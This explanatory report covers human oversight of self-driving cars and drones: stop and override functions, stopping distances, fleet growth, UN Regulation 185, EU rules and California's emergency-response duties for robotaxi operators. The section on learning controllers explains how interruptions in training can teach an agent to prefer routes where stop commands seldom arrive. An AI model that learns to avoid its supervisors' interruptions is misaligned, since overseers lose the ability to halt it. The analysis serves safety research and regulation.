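# Human oversight of autonomous cars and drones: requirements for stopping and overriding them, and whether they hold at scale

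## What it means to interrupt a self-driving car or a drone

A self-driving car has hardware and software, together called an automated driving system (ADS), that perform the whole driving task without a person watching the road. An autonomous drone is an aircraft with nobody on board. Its software flies the route while a remote pilot supervises from the ground. Both have a controller, the part of the software that turns sensor readings into steering, braking or thrust.

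An interruption is any act by a person that makes the machine stop or follow a different course from the one its controller chose. Pressing a car's brake pedal and ordering a drone to return home are both interruptions, as is a police officer's raised hand if the car responds to it. An override is a narrower kind of interruption in which the person's action or command replaces the controller's action rather than only halting it. For example, a remote operator overrides a stranded car by steering it around a fire engine.

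Governments have begun to write such powers into law, most recently in UN Regulation No. 185, part of a set of global rules for automated vehicles. According to a June 2026 AFP report in The Korea Herald, the rules were expected to take effect in January 2027.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about "kill switches" for vehicles usually mix three questions, and a good answer to one of them settles very little about the others.

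A stop command has to reach the car's brakes or the drone's rotors, take effect, and stay in force until someone lifts it. It can travel by wire, by mobile network, by radio or through the car's own cameras. On May 8, 2026, a command failed to stay in force, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Police directing traffic by hand at an intersection signaled a driverless taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, to stop. The taxi stopped, but when cross-traffic blocked its view of the officer and the intersection looked clear, it rolled forward into another vehicle. AutoSpies is an enthusiast site, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, gives the same outline.

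A vehicle can obey a stop command perfectly and still create a hazard. A car may come to rest on a railway crossing or across the doors of a fire station, and a drone may fall on somebody.

A controller might change its behaviour because people have stopped it before, but only if it is a learned controller, meaning that its behaviour comes wholly or partly from training on data or on rewards. Hand-written rules work the same way however often people stop the controller.

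### Levels of automation

Who can interrupt a car depends on how much of the driving the car does. The usual scale for this comes from SAE International, an engineering society, and runs from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person in the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives, with help |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over at any moment |
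| 3 | Drives under set conditions | May look away, but takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives within a set area or set conditions, and stops safely without help | Rides |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Rides |

Around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 technology, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a chapter of the International Energy Agency's yearly survey of electric cars. Level 3 is rare and may be getting rarer. Mercedes-Benz offered a system that drove at up to 95 km/h on some motorways and gave the driver ten seconds' warning before handing back control. At 95 km/h, a car covers about 260 metres in that time. The company dropped the system from its latest model update in early 2026 in favour of Level 2 technology, and BMW is reportedly planning to discontinue its own. Robotaxis, the driverless taxis now running in American and Chinese cities, are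 Level 4. The IEA does not foresee a Level 5 car.

Up to Level 3, interrupting a self-driving car mostly means that the person in the driver's seat takes over. At Level 4 there may be no one in that seat, so someone or something else has to be able to interrupt the car.

### Who can interrupt, and what they can command

- An occupant of a Level 2 or Level 3 car can brake or steer and so take over the driving. A robotaxi passenger usually has only a button or an app command that requests a stop, after which the ADS selects the place. In some vehicles there is nothing to grab: the Apollo RT6, built by the Chinese company Baidu, has no conventional steering wheel, as Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα* notes.
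- A remote driver sits outside the vehicle and steers, brakes or accelerates it in real time. This is a complete override, but the remote driver works from a video picture that is always slightly old.
- A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice while the ADS goes on driving: that a lane is closed, say, or which side of a parked lorry to pass. The assistant typically cannot apply the brakes. News reports tend to call both jobs "teleoperation", which hides the difference.
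- Police officers and firefighters mostly have no electronic channel to the car. They use hand signals, sirens, flares and cones, and the car's software has to recognise them. They can also telephone the operating company and ask its staff to stop or move a vehicle.
- The manufacturer or fleet operator can act on every vehicle at once, by suspending the service, closing a class of road to the cars or installing new software.
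- A drone's remote pilot can typically order the aircraft to hover, change course, return or land. Many drones also allow flight termination, a deliberate and immediate end to the flight, usually by cutting power or releasing a parachute. A drone that no longer receives commands is in a state called lost link, and it then follows instructions that someone stored in it beforehand.

Some fleet-wide commands take much longer to carry out than others. In November 2026, after a California regulator barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, the company halted freeway driving across the United States, The Straits Times reported. Restricting where cars may go is comparatively simple, and changing how they respond to a police officer took longer. Waymo started sending out its hand-signal update in mid-September, by AutoSpies' account, and finished on November 6, six months after the collision.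 Fleet-wide commands also carry a risk, because a mistaken order to stop would leave cars standing in traffic in every city the company serves.

### What counts as stopped

A car has a great advantage over an aircraft because it can stop where it is, but that is not always the safest place to stop. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue; the 2026 UN rules use "mitigated risk condition". The simplest way to reach it is to brake in the lane, which requires little of a system that may already be failing but leaves the occupants exposed to traffic from behind. Pulling onto the shoulder or into a parking place is usually safer once the car gets there, but it requires working sensors and a few more seconds of driving.

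No car stops at once, either. The distance it needs is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay between the command and the moment the brakes bite, and a the rate of braking. The first term is the ground the car covers at full speed during the delay. The second is the braking itself, which lasts v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres.

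A poor connection and a slow human reaction could together easily add two seconds of delay, which would double the car's stopping distance from 30 metres to 60. So a remote stop button cannot save a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead. The car's own collision avoidance has to do that, and the button is for situations that last longer.

A drone in the air cannot stop and switch off its motors the way a car can. A multirotor, which has several upward-facing propellers, can hover, but only while its battery lasts. A fixed-wing drone needs forward speed to stay up, so at best it can circle. Returning to base requires working navigation and enough charge for the trip, and landing on the spot requires clear ground underneath. The remaining option is to let the drone fall. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at 60 metres hits the ground about 3.5 seconds later at about 34 m/s,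 and if it was flying forward at 15 m/s, it lands roughly 50 metres further on. A parachute slows the descent but lets the wind carry the aircraft. The remote pilot therefore has to choose among risks, and the best choice depends on what is below.

### Controllers that learn

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called an agent, by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), selects an action, and then receives a number (the reward). For a car, the reward might be a small positive number for progress along the route and a large negative one for a collision. Over many steps the agent learns values, which are estimates of the total reward that will follow from a given action in a given state. One standard method, Q-learning, starts with arbitrary estimates. After each step it moves the estimate for the action just taken a little towards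 the reward received plus the highest estimated value available in the next state, usually discounted because that value lies in the future. The trained agent mostly selects the action with the highest value. During training it also takes some actions at random, which is called exploration, because otherwise it might never find better ones.

Interruptions during training can change which actions a vehicle learns to prefer. Suppose a delivery vehicle earns 10 points for driving down a certain street and 7 for taking a detour. If a supervisor halts it on half of its trips down the street, and a halted trip earns nothing, the street's average return falls to 5 and the vehicle learns to take the detour. This can happen even if nobody intended to teach the vehicle to avoid its supervisor and it has no representation of one. The result may be harmless here, but it would be less so if the option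 that scored best were a route with poor radio coverage, where stop commands seldom arrive. Researchers call an agent safely interruptible when interruptions during training do not bias what it learns.

How far the worry applies to commercial vehicles depends on how companies train them. According to the IEA, robotaxi companies monitor and analyse their fleets centrally and improve them through software updates. This suggests that most learning happens between versions, not during a trip. In that case, a stop in the street could influence later behaviour only if engineers added a record of it to the training data, and the effect would still depend on whether they trained on rewards or on examples of good driving.

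### How many machines there are

Robotaxi fleets are small compared with ordinary traffic, and estimates of their size differ somewhat. The IEA puts the worldwide total at 8,000 vehicles in 2025, more than double the year before, in around 20 cities. The AFP report in The Korea Herald gives the same figure for China and the United States combined, but few robotaxis ran anywhere else. Berg Insight, a market-research firm, counted 6,500 at the end of 2025, according to ITWeb's *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*.

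The best 2026 figures for Waymo and three Chinese companies add up to a little over 11,000 robotaxis. Waymo's recalls in November covered 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet, according to AutoSpies' reading of the filings. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*, and its finance chief, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026), was keeping to a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. Kauno diena's *Europa atsiveria autonominiams taksi, Briuselis taip pat nesnaudžia* gave June figures of about 3,000 for Baidu's Apollo Go and 1,000 for WeRide. The true total is probably higher, because the Kauno diena article's counts may be low. It put Waymo at about 3,000 cars, but a safety recall that month covered almost 4,000, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software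 glitch* (2026) reported.

Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, takes both numbers from Semafor, a news site that cited unnamed people familiar with the plans. The 2026 target looks doubtful because Waymo had 4,488 cars in late November and would have to add about 3,500 in six weeks. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, points out an obstacle to the 2027 target. The US bans imports of Chinese cars that contain connected or autonomous software, and Waymo's newest vehicles come from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr.

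The number of trips matters as much as the number of cars. Waymo completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If one in ten thousand of those rides needed human help, that would be about five a day.

The IEA cites estimates of 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis in 2035, concentrated in 40 to 80 cities. Lider's *Milijuni robotaksija stižu na ulice, prvo u Kini i SAD-u* attributes the same range to the Boston Consulting Group, so the two are probably the same estimate. Dnews reports that McKinsey's scenarios range from 1 to 2.5 million shared autonomous vehicles by 2035. Berg Insight expects 1.53 million robotaxis by 2036, and Kauno diena cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of about 6 million. Even the lowest of these is nearly ninety times the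 2025 fleet.

Delivery drones are harder to count because companies tend to publish the number of deliveries, not aircraft. In July 2026 Zipline (2026), an American company that describes its delivery network as the world's largest, reported more than 2.5 million commercial deliveries to date, all on fully autonomous flights. It made one million of them in the previous year, or about 2,700 a day. The following month Zipline (2026) announced a plan with Uber for one million a day. *Uber wants a million autonomous drone deliveries a day* (Popular AI, 2026), citing Reuters, gives the target date as the end of 2029. This is a company's ambition, not an independent forecast, but it gives a sense of what supervision would involve. If each delivery kept a drone in the air for ten minutes, a million a day would mean an average of about 7,000 drones in the air at any moment, and many more at lunchtime.

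## What vehicle approval rules require of stop and override functions

In Europe, Japan and many other markets, a manufacturer may not sell a new model of car until a government authority has approved it. This is called type approval, and one approval covers every vehicle of the same design. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), steps in afterwards if it finds a defect.

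On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted two sets of rules, one for each system. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 has much the same technical content, but each country has to write it into its own law. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of vehicle-regulation documents.

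### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 should enter into force on about 30 January 2027, which matches the date in the AFP report. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that belong to its 1958 agreement on vehicle rules six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and take effect when that period ends. Countries that object, or give notice that they will not apply the regulation yet, will not be bound by it.

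The GTR has no comparable date, which may be why reports differ about when "the rules" begin. Under the procedure in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the vote itself establishes the GTR. Each country that is party to a separate 1998 agreement should then start putting some or all of it into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot. The June vote therefore did not change what manufacturers must do in the United States. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with a comment period that runs until 31 July 2027. The updated guidance may include chapters on remote assistance and dealings with emergency responders.

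China moved faster, publishing a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on 30 July 2026. The standard applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's delegate had told the UN working party in January that the national rules built on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### Handing control back to a person

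Under Regulation No. 185, a person who wants to take over from an ADS has to deactivate it through a procedure with several steps. If a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) returned control as soon as someone pressed a button, it would cover 30 metres for every second the person needed to find the wheel and look up. The ADS therefore has to check whether the user is "suitably engaged" before it hands over control. Under the adopted text, signs of engagement include contact with the steering wheel and a gaze towards the area relevant to driving.

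The regulation separates features that rely on a fallback user (a person on board who must take over on request) from features that do not. This is roughly the line between Level 3 and Level 4. This distinction matters for deactivation because the occupant of a Level 4 car may be asleep, drunk or unable to drive at all.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the car must hand over control whenever a user asks. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, filed a batch of change requests in September 2026 (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In one, they warn that readers could take the text to mean that the automated driving system (ADS) must begin deactivation whenever the user asks. They want an ADS that needs no fallback user to begin deactivation only if it determines that the person is available to drive. In a companion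 paper, they ask for a clear statement that the ADS must respond to requests to deactivate. The two requests are compatible if the ADS can respond by refusing and giving a reason.

The procedure that these countries propose would work roughly as follows:

1. The ADS signals the start of deactivation in more than one way, for example with a sound and a light, and suspends any film or game that it allowed only because it was driving. An earlier notice to get ready does not count as the start.
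2. As the user takes the controls, the ADS gradually reduces its own control of the vehicle. If the vehicle begins to respond unsafely, the ADS may increase its control again.
3. If time runs out and the user is still not suitably engaged, the ADS ends the procedure and brings the car to a mitigated risk condition. If the user had asked for the handover, the ADS may simply carry on driving. Either way it promptly informs the user and gives the reason.

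Under this scheme, software would decide whether a person is fit to override it. That is reasonable for steering, because a half-awake passenger who grabs the wheel could cause a crash. But if a camera misreads a driver's face because of sunglasses or an unusual posture, a fit driver loses the override. The check is also much harder to justify when the passenger only wants the car to stop, because asking for that takes no driving skill and the ADS can choose the place.

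### Coming to a stop without a driver

If nobody takes over, or nobody is there to do so, the car has to stop by itself. The drafters of Regulation No. 185 settled late on a term for this. "Mitigated risk condition" came before the working group in February 2025, but a table in the draft still had "minimal risk manoeuvre" in May 2026. A proposal that month, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced it with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The newer term is weaker, which is sensible because a car stopped in a motorway lane still faces more than minimal risk.

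A matching proposal for the GTR set the deceleration for this fallback at 4 m/s², according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). By the braking formula given earlier, a car at 15 m/s would need 28 metres and just under 4 seconds to stop, not counting any delay before the brakes engage. At 130 km/h it would need about 163 metres and 9 seconds. This is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop, so traffic behind has some time to react.

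Draft guidance on the rules had suggested that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard for where the car should stop. SAE International objected in April 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports. SAE reads the rules as requiring features both with and without a fallback user to aim to stop in a safe location that traffic rules allow when they leave their operational design domain, the conditions that the manufacturer designed them for. The words "aim to" allow for cases where the car cannot reach such a place. China's standard is more specific, requiring that a Level 3 system be able to change lanes while coming to a stop if its user fails to take over.

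Much about the stopped state is still undecided. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain listed five reasons why a car might enter a mitigated risk condition in a paper of September 2026: a collision, a fault, a remote termination, leaving its operating conditions, and a fallback user who does not take over. The paper then asked how to define the condition, how to assess its risk, whether the feature should be deactivated afterwards, and what the car must do once it has stopped. An operator can settle such questions case by case for one stranded car, but if the same fault stops several hundred, it needs to know beforehand which of them may restart by themselves.

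### Directions from police officers

The draft GTR required a car to stay where it is after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", according to a February 2026 letter to NHTSA from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies that sell cars in the United States. The Alliance objected that the rule seems to rely on help arriving at once, which does not happen in many parts of the country. The objection is fair, because a car that has to wait for an officer could block a rural road for a long time. But the rule guards against the worse danger of a car driving off while somebody is trapped underneath it.

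The draft covers ordinary hand signals less directly. It requires the ADS to follow the traffic rules of the area where it operates, and traffic law generally requires drivers to obey a police officer. The Alliance accepted compliance with traffic law as a design objective but not as an enforceable standard in the United States, where states and cities write the traffic laws and many of those laws call for judgment.

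In May 2026, a Waymo taxi was involved in a collision after it lost sight of the officer who had stopped it. The collision illustrates a gap in a duty to obey traffic law, which does not specify how long a stop signal stays valid after the person who gave it is out of sight. The manufacturer has to set that time limit for engineers to test against.

Officers may also be unsure whether they are signalling to a person or to software. In October 2026 Japan proposed technical requirements for marker lamps at the front and rear of cars that are driving themselves, partly to help with traffic management and enforcement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan cited surveys in four countries in which about 70% of respondents wanted some outward sign of whether a person or software is driving.

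### Remote termination, and 19 uses of "remote"

Remote termination is the rules' closest equivalent to a kill switch. In an October 2026 paper on terminology, Britain describes it as disabling ADS features until someone rescinds the command. It therefore acts on the driving software, not the brakes or motor, and has no built-in expiry. Britain also lists it among the reasons for going to a mitigated risk condition, so the intended sequence seems to be that the command arrives, the car stops itself, and the feature stays unavailable until a person restores it. If so, the stop depends on the car's own systems, and a manufacturer that wants a stop independent of the ADS has to design it separately.

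The wording was in dispute until shortly before the working party adopted the drafts at its meeting of 19–23 January 2026. SAE filed a proposal to clarify the provision on 4 December 2025, and Australia's proposal had reached its third revision by 22 December, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2025).

In April 2026 a submission to the drafting group criticised the text of Regulation No. 185 for referring to "remote" things 19 times but defining only remote termination. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises the submission as a request that the drafters distinguish remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote intervention, and state which of them the regulation covers. The group had already received a proposal to define "remote user" a year earlier.

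The missing terms cover powers ranging from a remote assistant's advice to a remote driver's full control. If a regulation uses "remote intervention" without defining it, a manufacturer and an authority can disagree about which of these powers the manufacturer must provide for, record or report.

Britain's October paper sorts remote support into four groups: termination, fleet management (watching the vehicles without driving them), assistance and driving. It proposes to settle the definitions first, in a supplement that adds no new requirements. New requirements might follow later, including rules for how an ADS must behave when expected remote support does not arrive. Those rules may be the most important item for large fleets, because a network failure could leave every car in a city waiting at the same moment. They are some way off, since the timetable includes at least two rounds of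 amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Unclear reporting guidance also limits what anyone can learn from the fleets in the meantime. The reporting framework has an entry for cases in which an active feature required remote interaction to get through a driving situation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records that the drafters could not agree on how to explain this entry and compromised on a note that gives no guidance. One manufacturer might therefore count every question a car sends to its control room, while another might count only the cases in which the car would otherwise have stayed where it was.

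### The older rule for motorway driving

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later series of amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. Every car it covers has a driver in the driver's seat, so the drafters could describe the override in familiar terms.

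The driver can switch the system off with a dedicated control, which must have some protection against accidental use. The driver can also override the system by braking harder than it does, or by steering past a threshold set high enough to exclude accidental nudges. But even under the older rule, the system may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

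When the driver must take over again, the system issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the system begins to bring the car to a stop, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². Once the car has stopped, it may not move off again without manual input. A later section covers experiments on whether 10 seconds is enough for a driver who has been reading.

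A tester can check most of these requirements with a stopwatch and an accelerometer. The tester sits in the driver's seat, ignores the car's request to take over, and records when the car starts to slow and how hard it brakes. Such a test is harder to write for a robotaxi, where the person giving the order may be a passenger, a police officer or an employee in another city.

### European rules for cars with no driver

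Before the global rules were in place, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set out how authorities approve the ADS of a fully automated vehicle, such as a driverless shuttle. It explicitly requires that occupants have a way to ask the vehicle to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and stop. The manufacturer may also build its safety concept around an operator, on board or remote, who can request the same manoeuvre or confirm one that the vehicle proposes. The ADS, not the operator, does the driving throughout.

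The EU regulation also addresses a question Britain raised about the UN text. A stopped vehicle may move again only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. A passenger's stop request therefore does not hold the car indefinitely, and the software can clear the car to move again.

Under the EU scheme in place since 2022, a manufacturer can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type each year, according to a 2026 amendment, Regulation 2026/481. At that rate, registering a fleet the size of Waymo's, with 4,488 cars, would take three years if all the cars were of one type. The amendment is mainly about automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after the driver has got out. The European Commission considers that technology ready for large-scale production.

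### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to let a person interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state.

But the article does not apply directly to cars. Article 2(2) of the Act exempts products covered by certain older laws, including the EU's type-approval regulations, from nearly all its requirements. Articles 107 and 109 instead amend those regulations. Under the amendments, when the Commission writes new vehicle rules for AI systems used as safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight.

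For now, then, an approval authority cannot refuse a car for breaching Article 14. This probably matters little in practice for driverless vehicles, because an occupant can already request a minimal risk manoeuvre, which comes close to a stop button that leads to a safe state. The Act could matter more in future revisions, especially if the Commission reads "taking into account" as a reason to set requirements for remote operators.

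### How a manufacturer shows that the functions work

Approval under Regulation No. 185 covers the manufacturer as well as the car. An authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures by which it finds and controls risks from early design to the end of the vehicle's life. The manufacturer also submits a safety case, a structured document of claims, arguments and evidence. According to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an article on the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the safety case must show that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the rules prescribe no fixed test procedures for showing this.

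The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must show that each test environment, including the virtual tools, is credible, as UN News (2026) reported when the rules passed. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must also monitor cars once they are on sale and report serious occurrences, and each vehicle carries a device that records safety-relevant data.

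Simulators, test tracks and public roads are useful for testing different parts of a stop. A simulator can run thousands of fallbacks in traffic and show how often the car chooses a bad place to stop, but it reproduces radio delays, worn brakes and unusual gestures by police officers less well. On a track, engineers can measure the time from a remote command to the first braking, and repeat the measurement with a weak signal. On public roads, the car encounters real police officers and roadworks, but not often enough for engineers to learn much about rare failures.

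How much of this an authority will see depends largely on the manufacturer. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told delegates in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and "pass/fail criteria" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). The deceleration of 4 m/s² is a rare exception, but it concerns how the car brakes, not whether a person's command reaches the car.

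There are good reasons for this approach in general. No list of track tests could cover everything that a car meets in a city, and manufacturers could tune a car to pass a known list. For stop functions the case is weaker. The benchmark of the careful human driver is little help, because no human driver has ever had to obey a remote termination command, and so there is no human performance to compare with. At the same time, a stop command is unusually easy to test. An authority could send one and time the response, then check whether the car stays stopped until someone releases it. The manufacturer's safety case has to settle matters that a short list of fixed tests could cover:

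- the longest acceptable delay between a remote command and the start of braking
- what the car does if the command arrives garbled or the connection drops halfway
- how many vehicles the operator can stop at once without blocking junctions

Carmakers have also complained that the rules are vague. In its letter to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption of the GTR but called the human-driver standard impossible to measure at present. It also objected that the validation rules set no benchmark for how much testing is enough, yet in some cases cover the qualifications of individual staff who work on simulations. The Alliance wants fewer and more objective requirements, largely because American law requires standards that a company can check for itself. Someone worried about stop functions could accept much of this argument and conclude that the rules need a few numerical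 requirements.

Britain found a more basic problem in September 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its paper, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provision for how authorities should assess them, and some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement. Britain asked whether to align the assessment section with the requirements, simplify it or remove it. An official guidance document, which the working party submitted to the World Forum in November, may close some of the gaps, but it can only explain the rules, not add requirements.

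Responsibility is harder to assign when one company makes the ADS and another builds the car. Britain and its approval agency have looked at whether an authority could approve an ADS as a separate unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. This would spare suppliers repeated audits for each car model. They also listed drawbacks: the requirements are hard to split, companies might withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility could become unclear. A remote stop involves both companies' systems, since the command passes through the supplier's software to the carmaker's brakes.

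Japan told the drafting group in October 2026 that some companies now use a single AI model for the entire driving task, from perception to decision. It described these end-to-end systems as flexible and cheaper to deploy, but also as black boxes whose behaviour is hard to reproduce and whose accidents are hard to explain. Such a system may have no separate code for the stop function that an inspector could examine. If the same model both recognises an officer's raised hand and decides whether to brake, inspectors have to assess the function by observing what the car does. Japan proposed identifying the issues first and considering amendments afterwards.

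The Netherlands suggested another approach that month, an audited management system for AI that would cover training data, model development, checks and changes. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to reapprove a vehicle each time the manufacturer updates the model, which would help companies that release new software every few weeks. However, an authority that had seen the original car stop on command might never see the updated car do so.

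## What the law requires of companies that run driverless fleets

Someone has to give a robotaxi the command to stop, but vehicle approval rules include little about that person. Laws on operating a fleet partly fill this gap by specifying who must answer when a firefighter calls and what that person must be able to make the car do.

California has the most detailed rules of this kind in the United States. Its legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, after San Francisco's public safety officials complained about robotaxis. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) included the statute's requirements in a much larger set of regulations, which it adopted on 28 April 2026. The emergency-response duties took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). They apply to the "manufacturer", meaning the company that makes or installs the driving technology and holds the permit.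 Waymo is the manufacturer in this sense and also runs its taxis.

### Answering within 30 seconds

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to keep a telephone line for emergency officials and to staff it whenever one of its cars is on a public road. Staff must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice device so that an officer beside it can reach the same staff within the same time. The staff must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so a call-centre worker who cannot see where the car is or what surrounds it would not qualify.

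The DMV's regulation on situational awareness is narrower than the statute. The statute, in the text published by FindLaw (2025), requires the person on the telephone to have situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads. Read literally, that requirement would be impossible to meet for a fleet of thousands. The regulation refers to "the autonomous vehicle", so a worker can comply by calling up the right car on a screen.

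Remote staff must be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The "or" makes it somewhat unclear whether a company needs all of these powers. A separate provision more clearly requires that remote staff be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there, with the ADS performing no functions. This is stricter than the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, which let a vehicle move again once it passes its own checks. But stopping in the current path usually means stopping in a traffic lane, and an officer who wants the car out of the way also needs the power to move it.

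None of these duties sets a deadline for getting a stranded car off the road. The California DMV had proposed that companies applying to test driverless cars state their response times for retrieving vehicles and the number and location of their retrieval staff. It dropped the idea after companies objected that such information changes with operational needs, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the department's revisions. Applicants now describe only their staff's roles and responsibilities, and the DMV can ask questions after an incident. The objection was reasonable for exact figures, but companies could have committed to a minimum number of staff or a maximum response time.

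The omission matters most when many cars stop at once. If a fault stranded 200 cars and each needed five minutes of one person's attention, a team of 20 would take 50 minutes to deal with them all. The company could still comply with the rule throughout by having a few other people answer every emergency call within 30 seconds. Answering calls quickly can also be difficult. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, before the duty applied, Waymo kept a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes on one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

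### Clearing an area within two minutes

An emergency official can also order a whole fleet to leave or avoid an area by sending the company one message, which the statute calls an emergency geofencing message. The official can use any common means of communication, and must identify the area by street address, intersection or coordinates and say how long vehicles must stay away. The company must direct its fleet to comply within two minutes of receiving the message. The official can extend the period later.

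The two-minute limit applies only to sending the order, not to clearing the street. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers a mile in that time, so one that was a mile from a fire when the message arrived could be beside it before the order went out. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release that accompanied the rules, describes the result more strictly than the regulation does. Under its description, cars inside the area must exit and no others may enter. A company whose cars break the restriction may face limits on its permit or a suspension.

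Before officials can start sending messages, they must notify the company, which then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the necessary information. A fire department therefore needs to give notice well before an emergency in which a robotaxi gets in its way. Each message goes to a particular manufacturer, so a dispatcher in a city with several fleets may have to send several messages.

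Any channel that can redirect hundreds of cars can also be abused. Companies must certify that their vehicles meet current industry standards for resisting cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands". That covers forged commands sent to a car, but someone could instead phone the company and pretend to be a dispatcher. The statute defines emergency officials in broad, open-ended terms, and staff must check the caller's identity within the same two minutes.

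### The override that a car may not have

The DMV's press release lists access to manual override systems among the new requirements. The regulation itself is weaker, because it does not require a car to have an override system. If a car has one, police and firefighters must be able to use it to immobilize or move the car, and the company must train them.

The California DMV's earlier draft went further. Companies raised three objections, according to the Final Statement of Reasons. First, they argued that vehicle equipment is the responsibility of the federal regulator, NHTSA, and that the state statute covers only cars that already have an override. Second, some purpose-built robotaxis have no manual controls, so their makers might be unable to comply. Third, people could misuse published instructions for overriding a car. The DMV accepted the argument for matching the statute and limited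 the duty to cars with an override.

The objection about misuse is the weakest of these, because companies could give the instructions only to trained responders. The objection about federal authority is harder to answer. As a result, a firefighter facing a robotaxi with no steering wheel depends entirely on the company's staff and the radio link to the car. California requires a redundant communications network and a description of what the car will do if the link weakens or fails, but it does not require any control on the car that would work without the link.

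The statute exempts commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, such as heavy trucks, from the rules on voice devices and override access, but the telephone line and geofencing requirements still apply. The DMV may write separate rules for how trucks interact with emergency officials.

### Remote drivers and remote assistants

The California DMV's testing rules, which also apply to commercial fleets, set quite different qualifications for the two remote staff jobs.

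| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Performs some or all of the driving in real time | Gives information, advice or a revised goal, or tells the ADS to fall back to a minimal risk condition |
| DMV permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Held for at least three years | Valid |
| Driving record | No more than one violation point, no at-fault crash with injury or death, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No separate requirement |
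| Training | Certification for each type of task | Certification for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must describe how it assesses and reduces it | No equivalent requirement |
| Power to stop the car | Required | Required |

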